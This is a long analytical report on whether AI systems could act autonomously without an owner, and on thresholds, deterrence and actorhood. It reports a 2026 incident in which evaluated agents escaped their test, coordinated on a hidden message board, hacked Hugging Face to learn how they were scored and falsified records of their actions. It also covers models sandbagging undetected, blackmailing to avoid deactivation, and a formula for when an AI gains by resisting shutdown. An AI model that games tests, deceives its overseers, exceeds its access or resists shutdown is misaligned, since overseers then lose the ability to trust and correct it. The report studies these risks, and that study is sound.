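| Models cannot reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as identity checks | Partly out of date: models have copied themselves onto computers they hacked in controlled tests, but no public test shows them reliably passing identity checks |
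| Systems cannot combine these abilities over long periods in the real world | Unchanged: nobody has publicly shown this |

Some of this evidence was already old in February. The report's chart of replication tests covered Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, and the report gave a doubling time of seven months for time horizons, about twice the latest figure.

Bengio and colleagues also found that models showing signs of the relevant abilities, including evading oversight, typically failed in basic ways or got caught. That is less true now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But if a system can hide its behaviour when told to, evaluators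 can no longer count on basic mistakes to reveal a system that hides its behaviour for its own reasons.

The February judgement is out of date for a well-specified digital project lasting a week or two, with an exact checker. It still holds for a system that has to support itself in the real world, mainly because of the last row of the table, which is also the hardest to test. A laboratory can measure hacking or persuasion in an afternoon, but testing them together over months, against people trying to stop the system, would be slow and possibly dangerous.

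### Would it arrive gradually or suddenly?

One way to watch for the threshold is to list the abilities a takeover would require and track AIs' benchmark scores on them. The website TakeOverBench does this for several scenarios. In one, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, an AI uses communication, social engineering and long-range planning to steer events. The site's creators acknowledge that nobody can predict exactly how a takeover would unfold, but they claim that scenarios like this become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities.

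"Possible" is a weak claim because it would cover both the 16% and the 77% in the chain model. Benchmark scores cannot show which figure is closer, because a high score does not mean mastery. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. A list of abilities also doesn't show which ones a system could do without, and it leaves out the other two conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control: a propensity to use the abilities harmfully and a setting that allows it. The list is still useful for identifying which ability lags furthest behind.

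MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) compares two patterns of AI progress. In "crashing waves", models go from almost never succeeding at a type of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. In a "rising tide", they improve more smoothly. Across thousands of real-world tasks, the study found that AI was improving quickly but mostly smoothly, with crashing waves the exception.

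This is good news for workers, who should get some warning before AI can do their jobs. It is less reassuring about a system that needs many abilities at once, because in the chain model, smooth gains in each ability still produce a steep rise in how often the system succeeds at the whole task.

Recent results show both patterns. On the Remote Labor Index, which averages many separate projects, the best score rose in stages over about a year. On Zero Energy, where an agent succeeds only if it completes a series of dependent steps, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to succeeding in every completed run. A self-supporting system would be more like Zero Energy, so people may see its parts improve for years and still have little warning before the whole system works.

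### Where three companies set their thresholds

AI companies have tried to set capability thresholds in advance, defining the levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published safety policies and treats these thresholds as a common element. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

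The table compares three companies' thresholds for the abilities most relevant to long-horizon autonomy. The OpenAI column follows the company's April 2025 framework, except for the cyber rating, which dates from September 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Tracked; GPT-6 Astra rated "Critical" | No separate threshold | Critical level |
| AI research | Tracked, as AI self-improvement | Threshold; Anthropic says it has met it | Critical levels |
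| Autonomy | A subject for research, without a threshold | Part of a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Assessed as a general ability; a lower threshold covers stealth and situational awareness |
| Persuasion | Not tracked | No separate threshold | Critical level for harmful manipulation |

The three companies disagree most about persuasion. Google DeepMind's critical level covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to AINews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains*. OpenAI took persuasion off its list in 2025. Experiments could support either choice. In 15 minutes, an AI can be more persuasive than champion debaters, but most of the effect fades within months.

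Google DeepMind also explains most clearly how it sets its thresholds. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the critical level at the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow one. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less severe. It also sets alert thresholds to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If overall success can rise as steeply as it does in the chain model, these early warnings are more useful than precise final thresholds. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

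### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was then still in development. On 1 September it concluded that the model had them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
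- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on well-protected targets.

OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the first condition. ExploitBench uses known flaws, which might have appeared in a model's training data, so OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found two more flaws, both previously undisclosed, and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. The Zero Energy results, which came three months later, are more relevant to the second condition because AISI gave the models only an objective.

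OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating. This was consistent with its framework, which calls for safeguards when a model reaches a threshold but does not forbid release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and added monitoring that can stop the model partway through a task. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra does not refuse every forbidden request, OpenAI also relies on other defences, such as classifiers that look for misuse.

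### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely.

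Doubling the pace of progress means making as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would bring in two. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing threefold a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years at that pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company would have to achieve that in one year to count as having doubled its pace. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may speed up progress by much less.

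In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold had become harder and more subjective than the company would like. In July it changed the wording so that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI was doing much of the work. In August it put the acceleration at less than twofold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures.

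On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had concluded in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both can be true, because the document assesses one model and the filing concerns future models and the company's overall pace. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. This lets the company act before the evidence is complete, which makes sense when test scores reflect research done months earlier. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said how much acceleration it expects, from which models, or when.

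Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself, such as logging all critical AI-development activity and using AI to search the logs for threats, from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry.

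Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would also bind competitors, a constraint Anthropic had found missing when it dropped its pledge.

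### Whether separate thresholds miss combinations

A system could stay below every threshold and still be dangerous. Suppose companies set each threshold at a 95% chance of meeting one of the five needs. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each need would cross no threshold, yet it would meet all five 59% of the time. An agent could also use one company's model for hacking and another's for persuasion, and a company that tests only its own models would miss the combination.

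Thresholds based on ability alone can also rank models in the wrong order of risk. In an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then gave models very hard tasks in a simulation of the test, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it is the better hacker and the only one of the two that OpenAI rates "Critical". The hazard came from a combination of skill, a tendency to cheat and an opportunity.

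Developers still have good reasons to keep their thresholds separate, because different dangers call for different safeguards. If a model is too good at hacking, a company can train it to refuse certain requests and limit who uses it. Engineers would learn little about what to fix from a single score for overall danger.

Separate abilities are also easier to measure. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets several criteria, and one is that it can be measured, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. Setting a threshold can be hard even for one ability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes cyber thresholds as challenging to set and evaluate. A threshold for a combination would be harder still, because experts don't agree on which combination matters.

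Anthropic once had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is close to this report's subject. In 2024 it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing, because it had decided that replication at the level it first considered did not need stronger safeguards. It now puts more weight on whether models can speed up AI research, arguing in its policy that faster research alone could make all the other threats develop very quickly. This is a sensible early warning for an AI company, but it would not catch an operator who assembled a self-supporting system from existing models.

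These are good reasons to have separate thresholds, but not to rely on them alone, and all three companies have started to include combinations. OpenAI's second cyber condition requires planning as well as hacking. Google DeepMind assesses agency and tool use alongside each specific danger. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI goes furthest, combining ability with opportunity. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to apply in the near term mostly inside AI companies.

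None of the three has a threshold for earning money or for staying in operation on rented processors. As long as agents lose money in business, this omission does little harm. But under the chain model, the weakest ability deserves the closest watch, and for a system without an owner that is currently the ability to earn more than it costs to run. Companies could add this ability to their regular tests with little extra work, since simulated businesses like Vending-Bench already exist. They would also have to consider owners willing to run a system at a loss, because low earnings would not limit those owners.

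## How such a system would differ from states, companies and criminal groups

Governments already deal with organisations that break into networks, move money and hide from the police. An AI system that acted for months without direction would do some of the same things, so officials would probably start with the methods they use against hackers and hostile states. Some of those methods would still work, but others depend on things an AI system lacks, such as a body that police can detain.

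### A fourth problem and a country of geniuses

Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd list "artificial entities with agency" as the fourth of five security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The fourth problem is the only one in which the AI system itself is the threat. The other four concern what people and states might do with it: build a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power, help non-experts make dangerous weapons, or stumble into conflict while racing to be first. Mitre also warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that hurries to beat a rival to AGI has less time to check that it can control the result.

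Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It works alone for days or weeks, and millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks what a major state's national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027.

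The adviser worries first about the country's own intentions, second that terrorists could use its people as mercenaries, and third that a dictator or a company might control the country and use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, and it might bring changes too quickly for the rest of the world to stay stable. Only the first worry treats the AI system as an actor in its own right. In the second and third, the adviser could still concentrate on the people giving the orders.

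Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from completely obedient to alien. The analogy also leaves out running costs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cost on the Zero Energy range, 50 million copies working nonstop would cost about $4.8 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of Germany. Fewer copies would be enough if each worked much faster than a person, but for now, running anywhere near 50 million would require an extremely rich sponsor.

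### Five kinds of adversary compared

In the table, "observed" means something has happened in a test or a real incident, and "projected" means people expect it but nobody has seen it.

| | AI system without human direction | State | Company | Criminal group | Ordinary malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thousands of actions in a weekend (observed) | Days to years for major decisions | Days to months | Hours to months | Seconds, but along a fixed script |
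| Copying | Runs new copies on suitable processors (observed in tests) | Trains officials over years | Hires and trains staff | Recruits people it can trust | Copies itself to almost any vulnerable computer |
| Coordination among copies or members | Shares tasks and information, with some conflict (observed) | Law and chain of command | Pay, contracts and managers | Loyalty, fear and money | Little, unless its author directs it |
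| Growth with computing power | More copies and longer reasoning (observed); earns more processors (projected) | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Almost none |
| Dependence on territory or people | Data centres and their staff (observed) | Territory and population | Staff, customers and legal registration | Members and places to hide | Infected computers |
| Readable motives | Written reasoning, for those with access to it (observed) | Interests, history and public statements | Mostly profit | Mostly money | Its author's |
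| Traceability | Leads to a developer at first (observed); trail fades later (projected) | Leaves traces but can deny involvement | Public records | Payments, associates and habits | Reused code and servers |
| Exposure to punishment | No arrest; people can cut it off (observed) | Sanctions and retaliation | Fines, lawsuits and seizure | Arrest and seizure | None, though police can arrest its author |

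Much of the observed evidence comes from the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test, ExploitGym, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records for METR and the safety group Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

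OpenAI owned these agents, which ran on its machines and were trying to pass its test, so they were not independent actors. But OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone, and nobody directed them during the attack.

### Speed and copying

AI agents write faster than people, don't sleep and can act without waiting for a meeting. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that in one attack, AI agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events. The company used its own AI agents to analyse the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. Defenders with comparable tools can therefore make up some of the difference in speed.

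The advantage is also smaller for work outside computers. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world's response time may limit even very fast AI systems. The agent that built an iPhone app in 45 minutes still had to wait ten days for Apple to approve it.

A government that wants twice as many diplomats must spend years recruiting and training them. An AI system needs only more processors to add copies of itself, because each copy starts with all the original's skills. Ordinary malware spreads even more easily because it is small and runs on almost any computer. But it follows its author's script, so fixing the one security flaw it uses can stop every copy, whereas an AI agent can look for another flaw. Models have already copied themselves onto hacked machines in controlled tests. A population of copies that spreads and earns enough to cover its costs is still a projection.

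### Coordination among copies

Gang leaders have to win their members' loyalty and watch for informers. Copies of one model start with the same tendencies, so they might cooperate with much less effort. On the message board, one agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. Other agents delegated parts of their assignments and developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work.

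Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They expected the attack to help everyone's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused, describing the activity as malicious.

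Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to volunteer. Few human organisations could ask their members for such sacrifices so freely. But the sacrifice was often small, because some volunteers already expected to be disqualified for having seen an answer.

Some of this cooperation broke down into conflict, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the period under investigation. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended, including those of all the attack's central coordinators that investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped significantly, partly because the attack had produced little of use. A group of copies may therefore be vulnerable to losing its leaders, as a gang is, although any surviving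 copy has the skills to replace them.

### Computing power and the ground it stands on

Bollinger and colleagues expect an AI system's capability to grow with its computing power, which could create a feedback loop like the one in METR's rogue replication scenario.

Some evidence suggests that running more copies adds ability. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents on the board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. The idea that this extra ability would pay for more processors is only a projection, since agents running real businesses have mostly lost money. States, companies and gangs can also rent processors and run AI models on them, so computing power would favour an independent AI system only against opponents that had less of it or used it badly.

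Unlike a state, an AI system has no territory or population, and every data centre stands on some state's territory. Amodei regards the lack of a body as the best counterargument to his picture of AI systems as a country that could take over the world. He replies that AI systems could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. The second reply is stronger at present because AI agents have already hired people, though people can stop working for an AI system once they know they are doing so.

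### Profiling an adversary without associates

The June 2026 study by Bollinger and colleagues, for the research organisation Arcadia Impact, contains the most detailed attempt to profile an AI system as an adversary. It uses the Diamond Model, in which security analysts describe an attack in terms of the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victim, and use what they know about one to investigate the others. For instance, if two companies were attacked from the same rented server, one group may be responsible for both attacks, and the payment for the server may help identify the group.

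In the profile of an agent that has escaped its developer, the adversary is an advanced model or a set of copies. Its infrastructure is processors, access to paid AI services, and money. The developer is the first victim, followed by the cloud companies whose machines the agent uses. The agent takes resources wherever it can find them and doesn't choose victims out of hostility. Bollinger and colleagues use the term "threat actor" because it gives analysts a structured vocabulary, without claiming that the system has human intentions.

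The Diamond Model of intrusion analysis fails for AI agents in three ways. Analysts often identify human attackers through their associates and communications, which an AI agent would not have. They infer people's intentions from motives such as ideology or greed, whereas an agent's aims come from training that outsiders may not be able to examine. Finally, an agent could acquire in hours what human attackers would need weeks or months to get.

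The Hugging Face incident came a month later, and it suggests that the first two difficulties depend on who is investigating. The agents had names and coordinators and sent tens of thousands of messages, which is probably a fuller record of contacts than most gangs leave. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, but only because OpenAI gave them access. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it.

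Reading an agent's reasoning does not establish its motive either. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but more sophisticated tampering would have been harder to detect. Amodei adds that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. A company's interest in profit makes many of its decisions predictable, but an AI system may have no single aim that explains its behaviour so well.

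The study also describes an AI system that never escapes. In its example, a defence ministry lets a system manage military supplies, and the system gradually makes purchases and reroutes goods in ways that commanders did not intend. Everyone knows which system is acting, so the problem is noticing that something is wrong. There is no break-in and perhaps no single incident, and the ministry is both operator and victim. The system resembles a trusted employee exceeding their authority more than a hostile state or a gang. Bollinger and colleagues consider this kind of case the more immediate danger because it requires no new abilities.

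### Finding out who is responsible

An AI system's lineage includes the developer that trained it and the organisation that deployed it. Bollinger and colleagues expect that investigators will be able to trace this lineage early on, but that tracing it will become harder once the system has its own infrastructure.

Even the early stage can be slow. The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Willison reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was among those affected. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day, nine days after the intrusion began. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew that the attackers were programs in another company's test.

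The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed suggested that great sophistication used for a trivial aim is a useful clue in such cases. The agents at Hugging Face fit this description well, since hundreds of them broke into a company to find out how a test was marked. But an investigator would have to discover the aim before they could notice the mismatch.

RAND has examined how officials might respond while still uncertain, using a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, part of its Day After AGI series. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. In the first half, a cyberattack strikes vehicles, robots, and power and water systems across the country and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week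 later in the scenario, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents are spreading worldwide and taking control of factories, and they do not communicate.

In the first half, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
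- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks.

It would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that China attacked and a 40% chance that a rogue AI did. Mobilising fits the more likely explanation, but there is a 40% chance that it alienates the country whose help they most need while the rogue AI continues to spread. The participants therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

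Once participants knew that the attacker was an AI, they wanted rules of engagement, a back channel to China and an analysis of the AI's psychology. They also wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can damage electronics over a wide area. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others objected that the country might need those machines to recover.

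The exercise is better evidence of what people would ask for in such a crisis than of what would work. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of them. The designers also supplied the answer within a week. In the real case, the answer came only when the agents' owner found them in its own systems, and if a system had no owner, there might be nobody able to do that. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations. Mitre has urged the US government to plan for loss of control before it happens.

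### Could anyone deter it?

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would leave the actor worse off. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain that the threat must be clear and must change how the adversary weighs gains and losses. To be deterred, an AI system would therefore have to understand the threat, value something the other side could harm, and expect to be better off if it complied.

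Understanding is the easiest condition to meet, because language models can read a threat as well as people can. Delivering the threat may be harder, because the agents in RAND's scenario did not communicate, and a message to one copy might not reach the others or bind them. A system could also protect itself with a policy of ignoring threats, since threatening a system that will not react achieves little. People find it hard to keep to such a policy under pressure, but a program that could change its own instructions might do so more easily.

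Earlier research had found that models in simulated workplaces would blackmail decision-makers to avoid deactivation. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested whether the threat of an audit would reduce harmful behaviour. Three models received standing instructions that stated the probability of an audit, which varied from 0 to 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models increasingly took the figure into account in their written reasoning.

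This is evidence that the prospect of getting caught can influence a model. But Claude Sonnet 4 improved about as much when its instructions merely described the scenario as a behavioural test, so it may have been responding to signs of observation without weighing the punishment. Claude Opus 4 barely changed in that condition. The warnings also came from the models' own operator, whereas a system running elsewhere would be deterred only if it believed a threat from a stranger.

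The second condition is harder to meet. A state values its territory and its government's survival, and a criminal values money and freedom. In the same experiments, warnings that harmful behaviour would lead to the deactivation of other copies, or to layoffs among the engineering staff, made no consistent difference. The Hugging Face agents' willingness to end their own runs also suggests that threatening a single copy may achieve little. Threatening the system's goal might work better, but that would require knowing what the goal is. Retaliation could also harm third parties, because the data centre under attack would usually belong to someone else and serve other customers.

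The third condition may be the hardest. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models when a misaligned AI gains from confronting people, depending on how likely they are to shut it down and what confrontation costs. A simpler version shows the problem. Let V be the value to the system of continuing to run, p the chance that people shut it down even if it complies, q its chance of surviving a confrontation, and C the cost of confrontation. The system does better by resisting when

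qV − C > (1 − p)V

Suppose V is 100, q is 0.3 and C is 10, so resisting is worth 20. If p is 20%, complying is worth 80, so the system does better by complying. If p is 90%, complying is worth only 10, so it does better by resisting. Doubling C, the loss from confrontation, would then only make the two options equal, whereas lowering p to 50% would raise the value of complying to 50.

A credible promise can therefore matter more than a harsher threat, but people have good reasons not to make such a promise. If a system has broken into other people's networks, a responsible developer will want to shut it down whether or not it cooperates. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order. Such a requirement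 makes sense as a means of control, but it gives an AI system less reason to expect that complying would keep it running.

The July incident shows that an expected penalty can lead agents to try to hide their cheating when they have nothing to gain by following the rules. The agents wrongly expected the scoring program to disqualify them if it detected their cheating. An agent with an impossible task could not pass honestly, and many agents researched ways to avoid detection.

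Threats against the people behind AI systems are much more likely to meet all three conditions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage one another's dangerous AI projects as a deterrent. A government can understand such a threat, stands to lose an expensive project and can expect to keep its other projects if it stops. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what this proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is that rivals would have to detect a dangerous project early enough to stop it.

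If a system has no owner, there is nobody behind it to threaten. Defenders could still try to convince it that an attack would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Defenders would not have to promise to keep the system running, and the defences would be useful even if the system ignored them when planning.

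## Whether to treat it as an actor or as a product

An AI system that works for weeks without direction resembles both a product and an actor. A company made it and may profit from it, but people who deal with it may have to work out what it will do next. The distinction affects how people respond to harm. If a car's brakes fail, the victims can sue the manufacturer, whereas if a driver runs someone over, the police ask what the driver was trying to do.

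### What makes something an agent

Companies and governments seem to make decisions, although they have no brains of their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for calling such a thing an agent. It must have representations, or internal states that depict how things are, and goals that specify how things should be. It must also be able to process the two together and act on its surroundings when they don't match its goals.

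The first example is a small robot that rolls around a table, finds cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. An observer can predict its next move better by asking what it is aiming at than by studying its wiring.

None of the three conditions mentions consciousness, because they concern only what a state does. A company can expect a rival to cut prices, in the sense that its budgets and orders depend on that prediction, without being conscious.

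A group's view can also differ from its members' views. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand is high and the town will grant a permit.

| | Is demand high? | Will the town grant a permit? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board that followed the majority on every question would conclude that both conditions for building a factory hold and still refuse to build it. To be consistent, it needs a procedure that sometimes overrides a majority. If it votes only on the two conditions and derives the decision from the results, it will build a factory that most of its directors oppose. In the same way, a team of AI agents could end up doing something that few of them would have chosen alone.

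An AI agent that repairs a shop's payment page meets all three conditions while it runs, because it has a picture of the fault, a goal and tools. But the table-tidying robot meets them too, and nobody needs to bargain with it or deter it, because anyone can stop it by picking it up. An actor also has to be hard to overrule. Most of today's agents get their goal from a user, lose it when the task ends and stop when their owner closes the program. A system that held on to a goal for months, through restarts and attempts to stop it, would be much harder to ignore.

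### Tests from international relations

Political scientists had a similar problem with the European Union, which negotiates treaties but is not a state. They looked for a quality they call "actorness". Joseph Jupille and James Caporaso proposed four criteria for it in *States, Agency, and Rules* (1998), and the table applies them to AI.

| Criterion | Company-run AI agents in 2026 | A future system without an owner |
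|---|---|---|
| Recognition: others accept it and deal with it | People deal with agents such as the shop manager Luna, but a company employs the staff | Governments might have to deal with it without accepting it |
| Authority: it has the legal power to act | Only what its owner delegates | None |
| Autonomy: it is distinct from other actors and independent of them | Weak, since the owner pays and can switch it off | Strong, apart from its need for data centres |
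| Cohesion: it can form consistent preferences | Fairly good within one task, uneven across many agents | Unknown, since copies could disagree |

Autonomy and cohesion matter more here than legal authority or recognition. A ransomware gang has no legal authority, and governments refuse to recognise some of the armed groups they fight, yet both are plainly actors. Autonomy and cohesion depend on what a system can do. As long as agents lose money in business and need somebody to pay for their processors, an owner grants most of their autonomy and can take it away.

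### The claim that AI is already an actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems already function as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their reason is that AI systems now screen job applicants, decide on loans and make financial trades with little human involvement, so they have effects that only human institutions used to have. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should be a legal person.

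Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues blame much of the confusion in AI policy on what they call the analogy trap. Lawmakers fit AI into categories they already have, and each category captures only part of it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, treats AI partly as a product that must pass safety checks, partly as infrastructure and partly as an intermediary with a duty to be transparent. Product rules focus on the moment a product reaches the market, after its makers have made the most important design choices. As a remedy, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose checks and balances among the four actors, modelled on the separation of powers in a constitution.

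The criticism of existing categories is fair, but the examples show influence more than agency. When a bank's software refuses a loan, it may change the applicant's life, but the bank chose the software, wants it to refuse risky loans and can change its settings, so the applicant needs to anticipate the bank rather than the software. To show that an AI system is an actor in its own right, we need a case in which its behaviour departs from what its owner wants.

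### Who acted in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI did not want them to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" that showed agents could take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Each agent meets List and Pettit's conditions, because it had a working picture of the test, had the goal of passing it, and changed its methods when they failed. It is less clear whether the agents on the shared message board also made up a group agent. They had ways of deciding things together. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the others to consent or object. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues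 also found an agent that gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan before going ahead. A company that made decisions this way would be badly run, but it would still be a group agent.

Working in a group also changed what individual agents would do. OpenAI describes an agent that had concluded it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

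In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as trying to obtain test solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was more often to understand the program that scored the test. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records of earlier attempts was the main motive for about 30. Most agents had several motives. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records, but only 21 mentioned helping their peers.

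The agents showed little interest in deceiving people, as opposed to the scorer, and even less in warning them. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

The exact numbers make these findings look more certain than they are. AI agents did most of the sorting, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail, and they did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI examined the training and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a run that contributed to the main model.

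Many of the agents gathered access and passwords without a specific plan for using them, in case they proved useful. Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents wanted freedom or power for its own sake. Carlsmith's argument predicts this behavior, since access is useful for almost any goal. Cotra, one of the investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it concerned her more than the narrow cheating of earlier models.

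### Who was responsible

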